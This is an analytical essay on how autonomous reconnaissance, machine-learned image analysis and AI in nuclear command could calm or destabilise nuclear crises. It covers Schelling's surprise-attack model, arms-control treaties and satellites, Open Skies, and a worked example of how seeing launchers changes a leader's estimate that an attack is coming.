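# Autonomous reconnaissance, decision time and the stability of nuclear crises

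## Strategic stability, secure retaliation and the time a leader has

Nuclear-armed states constantly monitor one another's missiles, bombers and submarines, and machines do a growing share of this work. In autonomous reconnaissance, machines that move, search or classify with little or no human direction at each step gather information and do the first sorting of it. This matters in nuclear crises because it affects what leaders know about a rival's forces and how early they know it.

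Suppose two such states have been at odds for a week over a blockade. Before dawn, one state's image-analysis program marks eleven vehicles on a road outside a garrison where the other keeps mobile launchers, which carry and fire ballistic missiles and survive by moving and hiding. No analyst had been looking at that road. An officer passes the alert up, and the head of government hears that the rival's missiles are moving. The rival may be preparing to attack, or it may fear an attack itself and be moving the launchers as a precaution, since they are easy targets in a known garrison.

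Strategists disagree about the value of this early notice. Some think it gives a leader better information and more time. Others think autonomous reconnaissance systems speed up both sides until nobody can judge events as they happen. A third group thinks the value depends on how sure each government is that its own nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

### Stability and the fear of being struck first

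Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to start or escalate a war it does not want. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines it similarly and adds that a government may still choose war if it believes its core interests leave no other course. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on new military technologies, define it more narrowly as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. A situation could meet that definition even if a leader were badly frightened, so the broader definition is more useful here. Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability in which, during a crisis, neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted or frightened into it.

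*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) uses a formal model to examine how fear alone could start a war. The fuller version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be reasoning in the same way.

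Schelling then found that this spiral cannot, on its own, trap two calm people who calculate. In his illustration, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, falling victim to one at −0.5, and a simultaneous exchange at 0. Each side also has a known probability P of attacking when it should not, through madness or accident. When P is 0.2 for both, holding back is worth 0.64 to each side, while attacking a rival who means to hold back is worth 0.4, so both hold back. When P is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at P = 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack, so in this example it comes at 0.5. Fear of the other's fear does not change either side's choice, because both hold back below that threshold, and above it the risk of a mad or accidental attack is already reason enough to attack.

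An imperfect warning system does produce a spiral. It can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull (a false negative) or a seagull for an attacking aircraft (a false positive). For any given spending on sensors, a rule that reduces one error increases the other. As the danger of attack grows, a sensible commander accepts weaker evidence before launching, and so becomes more likely to launch on a false alarm. This increases the danger to the rival, which then accepts weaker evidence too. Each step is reasonable by itself, but both sides end up in more danger. In Schelling's model, two rivals with identical warning systems and equal odds of attacking on purpose would do best to agree to have no warning systems at all, provided that each valued peace above a successful surprise attack.

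That odd result assumes that an alarm leads to an attack. A state has no need to act on the alarm if it has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written for the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on this ability, which a state does not gain merely by owning nuclear weapons. A journalist had claimed that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate bases in very strong shelters, any given one would have about a one in a million chance of surviving.

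He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. First, it must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or dangerous false alarms. Second, it must survive the attack. Third, someone must decide to retaliate and communicate that decision. The force must then reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences and destroy the target despite shelters or evacuation. An attacker can concentrate on whichever hurdle the force seems least able to clear. Reconnaissance mostly affects the second hurdle, and warning mostly affects the third.

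Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system, rather than on cities. Schelling pointed out that a weapon that can find and destroy missiles gives its owner a reason to strike first, because it works best before those missiles are launched, whereas a weapon that can only kill civilians gives no such reason. Many people find this conclusion perverse. He also reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of survival. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) emphasises that the hard part of counterforce against mobile launchers and submarines is finding the target and tracking it until a weapon arrives. A better search system can therefore unsettle a rival even if its owner bought it purely for warning.

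Schelling also concluded that if each side trusts its weapons to survive and knows it cannot disarm the other, neither has much reason to react quickly to what may be a false alarm.

### From a detection to an order

Decision time is the minutes, hours or days a leader has between usable warning and the last moment at which a choice still matters. Much can happen before that warning arrives. It helps to split the path from an event to a nuclear order into six stages, though governments run them together, repeat them when new information arrives and may skip one under pressure.

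The first step is *sensing*, in which a satellite, aircraft, radar or listening device records something. *Classifying* is deciding what the record shows, such as whether eleven vehicles are missile launchers or fuel trucks. In *confirming*, officers look for a second source that could not share the first one's mistake. For a photograph, that could be a radio intercept, but not a second program that reads the same photograph.

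*Convening* means bringing together the people who must take part, and who they are differs by country. In the United States the president alone can authorise nuclear use, with advice from the defence secretary and senior commanders. According to Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, India gives the authority to a Political Council under the prime minister, and a separate Executive Council supplies it with information. *Choosing* means making the decision, which may be to wait. *Transmitting* means sending the order to the forces. In China, according to a 2024 report that Saalman cites, a nuclear order would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that would run a conventional campaign.

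Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that carry warning to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. US documents often call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. Software can speed up sensing and classifying, but it can do much less to shorten the time a handful of people need to get on a call, take in the news and argue. How long each stage lasts depends on the weapon and the state.

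There are two kinds of warning, which people in a hurry confuse. Strategic warning is evidence, hours to months ahead, that an opponent is preparing to attack. Tactical warning is the detection of an attack already launched, for instance when an infrared satellite records the heat of rocket motors. The launchers on the road are at most strategic warning. A leader with strategic warning has time to call the rival or raise the readiness of their own forces, and can also choose to do nothing. But strategic warning concerns the opponent's intentions, and a photograph of a launcher is poor evidence of those. Tactical warning concerns a physical event, so it is simpler to assess, but the leader has little time to do so.

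A government that doubts its forces would survive an attack can still retaliate by adopting launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Trinkunas and Lin list this policy among the changes states might make if new technology exposed their forces. It keeps the missiles from being destroyed before launch, but it makes the decision depend entirely on tactical warning that may be false.

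Pre-delegation gives subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It guards against an attack that kills the leader or cuts communications, but it also removes the leader from the last stages of the decision. The Soviet Union built a machine version, called Perimeter, in which a machine would determine whether the conditions set by humans had been met. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet military ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, according to Horowitz, the system would detect a nuclear attack, query the General Staff and, if it got no answer, pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order.

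Leaders can also go wrong with accurate information. Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act by someone who does not know it crosses the opponent's threshold. Horowitz et al. (2019) distinguish it from accidental escalation, which nobody intends, such as a malfunction or the actions of a unit out of control. In the blockade crisis, the leader might respond to the launcher movement by sending bombers aloft as a precaution. If the rival reads the bombers as the start of an attack, the escalation is inadvertent, even if every sensor worked perfectly.

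### What makes reconnaissance autonomous

Engineers use the terms automatic, automated and autonomous for machines that operate without a person at the controls. An automatic device gives a fixed response to a simple trigger, as a tripwire alarm does. An automated system, such as an airliner's autopilot, follows a longer set of instructions that covers many possible inputs. An autonomous system is given a goal and works out the steps itself. For example, an undersea vehicle sent to search an area chooses its own route and changes it when it detects a sound. The categories overlap, and Horowitz and colleagues mostly use "automated" and "autonomous" for the same systems. They distinguish supervised autonomy, in which a person watches the machine at work, from full autonomy, in which it runs for some period with nobody watching. A system with a human in the loop is more tightly controlled, because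 it cannot take a given action unless a person actively authorizes it.

The software may be rule-based or machine-learned. In a rule-based system, people write the rules, typically as many if-then statements. Militaries have used such systems in nuclear operations for decades. They are dependable in situations their designers foresaw but often perform poorly in others. A machine-learned system derives its behaviour from examples. Engineers show it thousands of images with and without launchers, and it finds patterns that distinguish them. It can handle images that no rule anticipated, but nobody can check it by reading its rules, and an opponent can sometimes craft an input that fools it. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged machine-learned systems too immature to run high-risk nuclear tasks without human control, but the field has moved quickly in the seven years since.

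Machine learning and autonomy are separate properties. A drone that patrols by hand-written rules may have a lot of autonomy, while a learned classifier that runs only when an analyst opens a picture has almost none.

In 2026 autonomous reconnaissance consists mainly of satellites with automated image analysis, long-endurance aircraft, undersea vehicles and data-fusion software. The satellites repeatedly take optical or radar pictures of the same places, and a program compares each picture with earlier ones, marks objects that have appeared or moved, and ranks them for an analyst. The opening example describes a system of this kind. Saalman lists the Jilin-1 satellite and the five-satellite Taijing-4 03 constellation among China's nuclear-related systems that incorporate AI, but puts them under simulation and modelling, and it is unclear from the entry whether the software searches for launchers.

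Long-endurance aircraft, such as China's uncrewed BZK-005, can stay over or near an area for many hours, which a satellite in low orbit cannot. Crewed aircraft carry similar equipment. The US Air Force announced in 2023 that it would fit B-52 bombers with AgilePods, detachable units whose sensors use AI. Because the B-52 is also a nuclear bomber, a rival who sees one approaching cannot easily tell a reconnaissance flight from an attack.

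Undersea vehicles could search for missile submarines, the hardest nuclear forces to find, or listen along their routes. Current hardware falls well short of what these tasks require. Saalman describes an Indian vehicle, shown at a defence exhibition in 2020, that can operate at 1,500 feet for eight hours, while missile submarines patrol for weeks. The Indian shipbuilder Mazagon Dock is developing much larger vehicles that could operate in swarms, and China also has undersea vehicles, but a development programme is weak evidence that any country can follow a submarine across an ocean.

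Data-fusion software combines images, intercepted signals, radar tracks and older intelligence into one picture. It may matter more than any single sensor, because a moving launcher that leaves a faint trace in each of four sources can stand out when the traces are matched. Combining sources can also hide where a claim came from. A general who sees a red symbol on a map may not know whether four sources support it or one source was counted four times. Fusion software that also recommends options, while a person formally decides, is a decision-support system. The obvious hazard with both kinds of software is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

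### How far AI has entered nuclear warning and command

The United States has taken AI less far into nuclear operations than much of the commentary suggests. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), a June 2026 interview with two defence analysts, describes AI in nuclear operations as one Pentagon concern among many and "clearly taking a back seat". Some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but the Pentagon is putting its effort into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran.

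AI that classifies reconnaissance data can shape a nuclear decision without entering any system labelled nuclear, because intelligence analysis is where a government would learn that launchers had left their garrison. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes AI's role in national security as still nascent across the nuclear-armed states, and observes that few studies cover the full range of systems that influence nuclear decisions. A survey confined to launch systems could find almost no AI and still miss its use in the analysis that informs those decisions.

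American plans for AI in nuclear command are clearer than how it is used now. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The Air Force's nuclear weapons centre lists possible uses across its communications equipment, including the president's conferencing system, where AI would affect the convening stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that early-warning sensors and decision-support tools will come first. None of these sources shows what operators use today, and the government published no review of its nuclear posture in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and the Climb to Modernize NC3* (2026) notes that scholars and policymakers have paid less attention to the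 renewal of the command system than to the new missiles, bombers and submarines.

Saalman reports that China's radars and early-warning platforms include AI for decision-making and situational awareness. The evidence comes largely from technical journals, news reports and industry, and it does not show whether the software helps to detect a missile attack or only tracks aircraft. An official Chinese paper of November 2025 lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities the country is building, but gives few details. Saalman is cautious about what AI would do for Chinese command, writing that it would "ostensibly" help to sift data and pass it on.

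India discloses less, and the main official account of its nuclear command is a press release from 2003. A July 2022 government report on AI in defence covers surveillance, robotics and autonomous weapons, among other subjects, but never uses the word "nuclear". Saalman found that Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. There are signs that AI is used to manufacture India's nuclear-capable missiles, but this does not affect how fast a warning reaches the prime minister.

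Any long inventory of "AI in nuclear systems" should also be read with caution. Saalman's list for the United States includes maintenance software for aircraft and machine learning for particle accelerators. Counting such entries exaggerates AI's role in warning and command, while secrecy causes an undercount of unknown size. Horowitz, who has also worked on these questions inside the Pentagon, concludes that researchers do not yet have the evidence for an empirical assessment.

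Even less is publicly known about the other six nuclear-armed states. The best-known Russian case is Perimeter, a Soviet design that did not use AI, and outsiders know far less about what Russia has added since. Britain and France have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but outsiders can learn little from this about the software in their warning systems. Pakistan and North Korea publish few details of nuclear command, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

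## The case that autonomous reconnaissance makes crises safer

People who expect autonomous reconnaissance to make crises safer argue that a leader who cannot see what a rival is doing has to guess, and that fear makes the guess worse. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Hersman, Younis and colleagues, 2020) reports that for most of the nuclear age, governments treated better knowledge of a rival's forces as good for crisis stability and nearly free of risk. Such knowledge made warning more accurate, gave leaders longer to decide and eased the pressure to fire weapons before losing them. On this view, machines that search more ground and sort more pictures should bring more of these benefits.

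Horowitz and colleagues set out the argument in 2019 and gave equal space to the dangers. They wrote that software could reassure leaders that no attack is coming by giving them better insight into a rival's operations. It could also make surprise attacks less feasible and so weaken the incentive to strike first, and automation used well could give leaders more time. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an essay for the British institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) likewise thinks that AI in early warning and reconnaissance could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it lengthens decision time. These claims combine four mechanisms, and one can fail while another works.

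### Four ways to calm a crisis

The simplest mechanism is that governments see preparations for war earlier. A country preparing for war usually moves vehicles, fuel and people, and Horowitz and colleagues describe two ways for software to detect these signs. Analysts can list known indicators and have a program alert them when one appears, much as antivirus software looks for known malicious code. A machine-learning system can instead model normal activity and flag departures from it, including some that nobody thought to list.

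The gain from autonomous reconnaissance is in strategic warning, because software can add little once a missile is in the air. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, puts missile flight times at between eight and 35 minutes. Satellites already detect a launch within seconds, so he expects AI to improve launch detection only slightly. A program that detects unusual traffic at a missile garrison before a launch could give a leader days of warning.

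Leaders can also see when a rival is not making preparations, though this takes more work than spotting preparations. One photograph can prove that a launcher has left its garrison, but analysts must check every garrison, and check again the next day, to conclude that none has left. Machines can do this repetitive work with little human effort. In the blockade crisis, the leader might learn that all the rival's other garrisons look as they did a month ago.

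This kind of reassurance may extend to a state's own forces. In a policy brief in Erskine's collection *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Benjamin Zala argues that better anomaly detection could make a state more confident that its second-strike forces would survive. For example, a navy that found no signs of pursuit around its missile submarines would have less reason to fear losing them, provided its sensors were good enough to detect a pursuer. But the absence of warning signs can prove only so much because, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, indicators cannot show what is in the minds of leaders, who may not yet have decided whether to attack.

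Third, surveillance can deter a first strike by changing what the attacker expects. A government that expects its rival to notice its preparations must also expect the rival to disperse launchers and send submarines to sea, so a first strike would destroy less. In Schelling's model, if likely detection cut the value of a successful surprise attack from 0.5 to 0.2, two calm governments would hold back until the risk of a mad or accidental attack reached 0.8 instead of 0.5. Surveillance has this effect only if the potential attacker knows about it, at least roughly.

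Some statistical evidence supports this mechanism. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied how having reconnaissance satellites related to military disputes between states. In an essay for the Lowy Institute, they say their data cover 1950 to 2010 and conclude that satellites make surprise attacks harder and appear to have contributed to peace. Most such disputes involve conventional forces, however, and the effect of satellites is hard to isolate because countries that have them also tend to be rich and powerful. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a counterexample, since satellites had shown the build-up for months. Gartzke and Early conceded, while the troops were still gathering, that exposure does not always stop an aggressor.

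Finally, using machines to sort reconnaissance data can give people more time to think. Horowitz and colleagues argue that if fewer steps separate an order from a launch, leaders can spend more of the available minutes weighing ambiguous information. However, removing steps can also remove safeguards.

The idea is much older than modern AI. In the 1950s the United States began building SAGE, a network of 24 command centres whose computers combined radar data on Soviet bombers and directed aircraft and missiles to intercept them. Long-range missiles later made the centres too vulnerable. The North American air defence command, NORAD, now assesses satellite and radar data and passes the result upwards in stages, so that senior leaders do not have to take in all the information at once. But after such efficient sorting, they may have little left to think about. Sankaran quotes the physicist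 Richard Garwin's complaint that the system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes lower-risk applications as those that leave time for human review, have clear criteria for judging performance and can be isolated if they fail. Sorting satellite pictures days before a possible attack leaves time for review, but it is hard to set clear criteria for the software's performance because nobody has a record of real preparations for a nuclear first strike to test it against.

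### Software that makes the case for restraint

Sankaran thinks that faster sorting addresses one kind of stress in nuclear command, having too much information and too little time, but not the other, the fear of causing enormous loss of life by mistake. To relieve that fear, he proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alert is false. It would compare the alert with past false alarms and examine it from several perspectives besides the technical one. An officer who doubted the alert would then have grounds to resist the pressure to respond.

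His models are two officers who showed restraint in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, reported that a satellite alert of five American missiles was false, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, still recommended against raising American readiness. A presidential advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

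Perroots's case is closer to autonomous reconnaissance, because his evidence concerned movements on the ground rather than a launch. But it does not clearly support the optimists. He stayed calm without knowing how frightened Soviet leaders may have been, and it is hard to say whether better information would have led him to calm them or to raise American readiness after all. Sankaran's proposal to train the algorithm on earlier false alerts is also flawed. No country has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival, so every past alarm of such an attack was false, and a program trained only on those alarms could learn to dismiss alarms altogether.

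Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, in a 2024 article that they summarise in Erskine's collection, hope that AI can help leaders understand a rival's fear. They want leaders to have what they call security dilemma sensibility, an openness to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and that one's own actions helped to cause it. AI could search historical and current data for patterns that analysts overlook, and its lack of emotion would complement human judgement. Holmes and Wheeler use thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer to illustrate how such help might work, but these cannot show that leaders would accept it. They also warn that relying heavily on AI could reduce the face-to-face contact through which leaders build trust.

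The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, tried something similar. It developed a program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when a pre-emptive strike had become necessary. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted their leaders' fears, and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears. The same could happen with software intended to promote empathy.

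### How one picture can calm or alarm

A small calculation shows when reconnaissance would prevent a first strike. All the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the leader in the blockade crisis must either strike now or wait. The leader's country loses nothing if peace holds, 100 if the rival strikes first, and 80 if it strikes first itself, because the rival retaliates with whatever weapons survive. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 100 times the chance of attack, as the leader judges it. A leader who wants only to minimize expected loss strikes when that chance exceeds 80%. If a first strike would destroy most of the rival's weapons, the loss from striking might fall to 30, and the threshold would fall to 30%.

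The leader initially believes there is a 40% chance that the rival intends to attack. Assume that a rival that intends to attack disperses its launchers 90% of the time, and one that is only frightened does so 50% of the time. In 100 such crises, the rival would intend to attack in 40, and it would disperse its launchers in 36 of those and leave them in garrison in four. In the other 60, the rival would only be frightened, and it would disperse its launchers in 30 and leave them in garrison in 30.

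The launchers are therefore in garrison in 34 crises, and an attack follows in four of those, or about 12%. They are dispersed in 66 crises, and an attack follows in 36 of those, or about 55%.

| What the leader sees | Believed chance of attack | If striking first costs 80 | If striking first costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No picture | 40% | Wait | Strike |
| Launchers in garrison | About 12% | Wait | Wait |
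| Launchers dispersed | About 55% | Wait | Strike |

If striking first brings a loss of 80, the leader always waits, so the picture doesn't change the choice. The optimists' case is strongest when the loss is 30, because the picture then prevents a first strike in 34 crises out of 100, and in 30 of those 34 the rival never meant to attack.

The result reverses when the leader starts out less worried. If the leader initially sees a 25% chance that the rival is about to attack, and would strike first only above 30%, the leader waits without reconnaissance. Seeing dispersed launchers raises the estimate to about 38%, so the reconnaissance causes the leader to strike. The launchers would be dispersed in 60 crises out of 100, and in more than half of those the rival would only be frightened.

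The same photograph can have opposite effects on two leaders. Suppose a second leader, also starting from 40%, thinks an attacker would often keep its launchers in garrison to preserve surprise. This leader puts the chance of dispersal at 50% for an attacker and 90% for a frightened defender. Seeing dispersed launchers then lowers the leader's estimate that the other side is an attacker to about 27%, just under the 30% threshold, so the leader waits.

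Holmes and Wheeler's advice would also change the calculation. A leader who realised that their own bombers had frightened the rival might raise their estimate of the chance that a frightened rival would disperse its launchers from 50% to 90%, the same as for an attacker. Seeing dispersed launchers would then leave the belief at 40%.

Nobody has measured these percentages for a real nuclear crisis. Horowitz and colleagues note that a country preparing a pre-emptive attack may look much like one preparing to respond to an attack it fears. A sharper image of the launchers would not show which of the two the country is doing.

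### Satellites and the arms treaties

Reconnaissance satellites provide the longest record of using machines to watch nuclear rivals. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that American and Soviet satellites ended the shortage of intelligence that marked the early Cold War. They also let each government check whether the other was keeping to arms limits.

Arms treaties use the term "national technical means" for satellites and other sensors that a state operates itself. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. In both, they promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or obstruct them through deliberate concealment. The interim agreement was meant to last five years, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but later treaties kept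 the rule against interference, the last of them being New START, signed in 2010.

The rule was useful in crises as well as for counting weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* explains that it gave Washington and Moscow confidence that neither was attacking the systems that would warn of an attack. If a warning satellite stopped working while both sides were keeping the promise, it was easier to believe the cause was a technical fault.

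Russia suspended its participation in New START inspections in 2023. According to *After New START* (2026), American officials nevertheless reported that Russia stayed below the treaty's limits until the treaty expired. This suggests that satellites and other national means could do much of the monitoring without inspectors, although analysts had years of earlier inspections to draw on.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that in September 2025 Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year, but without verification. The United States never replied and wanted a new treaty instead, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). Both countries still have their satellites, but New START no longer protects those satellites from interference. The Council on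 Foreign Relations warns that analysts who see signs of interference with a warning satellite could now suspect an attack is under way.

Both Messmer and Zala see treaty verification as a promising use of AI, and the satellite record supports them. That record is weaker evidence about crises, because treaty monitors count launchers over months, while a leader in a crisis wants to know where the launchers are now and why they moved.

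### Open Skies and the importance of consent

Members of the Treaty on Open Skies went further than tolerating satellites and let one another's aircraft fly over their territory. President Eisenhower had proposed such flights between the United States and the Soviet Union in July 1955, but Moscow refused, claiming they would be used for extensive spying. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* recounts that President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. The treaty was signed in 1992 and entered into force in 2002.

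Members of the Treaty on Open Skies could fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, while France and Germany each had to accept 12 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Treaty on Open Skies*). Officials from the observing and observed countries could fly in the same aircraft. Researchers quoted by The Moscow Times (2021) pointed out that most of America's European allies had no reconnaissance satellites, so the flights were especially valuable to them.

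Russia later banned Open Skies Treaty flights over Chechnya and near its border with Georgia, limited flight distances over Kaliningrad and restricted altitudes over Moscow, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Trump administration gave such limits as its main reason for leaving the treaty in November 2020. Russia denied any violation and left in December 2021. According to The Fulcrum, it argued that the remaining members might share their data with Washington. The other 32 members pledged to continue, but SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that none of them can now fly over Russia or the United States.

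It is hard to credit Open Skies flights with keeping the peace, because Moscow refused them at a tense point in the Cold War, accepted them as hostility faded and left the treaty after hostility had returned. Good relations may have been more a cause of the flights than a result of them.

Consent also makes observation more reassuring to both sides. A government planning a surprise attack would probably not want foreign officers photographing its bases, so agreeing to flights reassures a rival even before any take place. A drone sent without consent provides no such evidence. Under Open Skies, the observed state's officials were on board and knew where the aircraft had been. After covert observation, a government has to guess what its rival has learned, and it may assume that the rival can now find every launcher.

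A government that consents to observation can also keep observers away from what it most needs to hide, which is where covert reconnaissance would be most useful. Hersman and colleagues point out that older warning systems worked at long range from outside the rival's territory and offered little help with a first strike. Newer systems can enter a rival's territory or computer networks, and the rival may be unable to tell general surveillance from a search for targets.

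Satellite reconnaissance falls between invited flights and covert intrusion. Neither superpower asked permission before sending satellites over the other, yet both came to accept the practice and protected it in treaties. Optimists can reasonably hope that governments will accept newer kinds of reconnaissance too. But satellites orbit outside national airspace, and no arms treaty gives similar protection to a drone near a missile garrison or an undersea vehicle near a submarine base.

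## The case that autonomous systems outrun human decisions

Leaders who gain time from earlier warning can lose it once a rival has the same systems. Horowitz and colleagues think automation used well could give leaders more time, but they concede that machine-speed reactions may help when one side has them and do harm when both do. Other writers base their whole argument on the case where both sides have them. They expect autonomous systems to speed up crises and wars until leaders cannot keep up, and frightened governments to respond by making their nuclear weapons quicker to launch.

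Most of these writers write more about weapons than reconnaissance. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) discusses machines that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone that only takes pictures cannot start a battle alone, but it can find targets for such weapons.

### How faster fighting could reach nuclear weapons

The argument starts with reaction time. A remotely piloted drone has to wait for its operator's command to arrive, while an autonomous one can act at once. If two otherwise equal aircraft meet, the one that waits will probably lose, so each side has a reason to let its aircraft act without an operator's command. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep general oversight and to make any decisions that can wait a few seconds for a signal or a few minutes for thought. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary,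 said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. He added that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

An autonomous system may formally remain under human supervision even when it acts too fast for the supervisor to intervene. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) notes that Human Rights Watch uses the term "human on the loop" for supervised autonomy in which the supervisor can override the machine. If an engagement lasts two seconds, the supervisor has no time to use that override.

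Horowitz and colleagues reason that small advantages then accumulate and speed up conventional war as a whole. Aircraft that evade air defences complete more of their missions, and a force with many such machines can run whole operations too fast for a slower opponent to match. Some Chinese scholars call the end point a "battlefield singularity", where the fighting moves faster than human decision-making. Machine speed may bring a quick victory, but according to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warned that it can also bring a quicker defeat.

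The argument extends to nuclear weapons because governments fear a quick defeat. A government losing a war over several weeks can see defeat coming and try to negotiate, but in a much faster war its leaders might not learn they were losing until the enemy was close to killing them or destroying their missiles. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms of cheap drones make it more tempting to strike first, because they put no pilots at risk and can attack from many directions. They doubt that an attacker would trust a swarm to disarm a nuclear rival, but think the possibility would make both governments more nervous.

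Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025) notes that American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and that Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An autonomous weapon sent against conventional targets could therefore damage part of a nuclear force. Horowitz and colleagues also worry that an autonomous program attacking a military network could accidentally enter the nuclear part of it.

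Leaders who fear such losses may raise alert levels, adopt launch on warning, pre-delegate launch authority or, at the extreme, automate retaliation. These measures make it harder for an enemy to disarm the state, but they also leave less time to catch a mistake. A rival that learns of them also has more reason to hurry.

The last part of this chain is older than AI. SIPRI notes that the United States and Russia already keep nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India typically store their warheads away from the launchers in peacetime, so a mistaken order would take longer to carry out. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that computers and better sensors were already speeding up war and mixing nuclear with conventional forces, and would have done so without AI, which he regards as a multiplier of this trend.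 If he is right, much of the danger would remain even if AI were kept out of nuclear command.

The war in Ukraine is a partial test. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. In 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to explicitly include drones among the "aerospace attacks" that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. This fits the prediction that governments under such pressure adopt riskier policies. But Russia has not used nuclear weapons, and because Ukraine has none, the two countries were never in a race to launch first.

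### Acting before anyone understands the warning

A crisis can also speed up without autonomous weapons. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a short commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, separates warning, which software can speed up, from interpretation, which also requires leaders to consult allies and consider how a response would look to the other side. Phua gives the example of China's military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, when neighbouring governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not tell whether China was sending a political signal or preparing for war.

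Phua's central observation is that leaders need less confidence to respond to what they see than to interpret it. In the blockade crisis, the leader does not know why eleven vehicles have left the garrison, but it seems prudent to put bomber crews on standby and send two more drones. The rival sees both moves and disperses the rest of its launchers. By the time analysts establish that the first eleven vehicles were on a routine exercise, this no longer helps much, because the rival is now dispersing out of real fear.

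The commentary offers no data, and Phua says that neither the Taiwan exercise nor the Cold War's false alarms show that AI will cause such a crisis. But his version of the speed argument applies most directly to reconnaissance. It also suggests a remedy that does not require slower sensors. Before acting on a warning, leaders would ask whether the other side will see the response and whether they can reverse it. Putting crews on standby inside a base might pass this test, but sending drones to the border would not.

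### Two machines reacting to each other

Two automated systems can both work as designed and still produce a result that neither owner wanted. Altmann and Sauer cite a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller's program set its price slightly below the other's, while the second seller's program set its price about 27% above the first's. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27%. Neither program had an upper limit, and the price kept rising until one of the sellers noticed.

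The same arithmetic could apply to drones. Suppose two rivals each use software that keeps 10% more drones in the air than it counts on the other side. If one side starts with 20, it will have more than 40 after eight replies. If officers made these adjustments once a day, they would have over a week to notice that the rule was foolish. If software made them every five minutes, people would have only 40 minutes.

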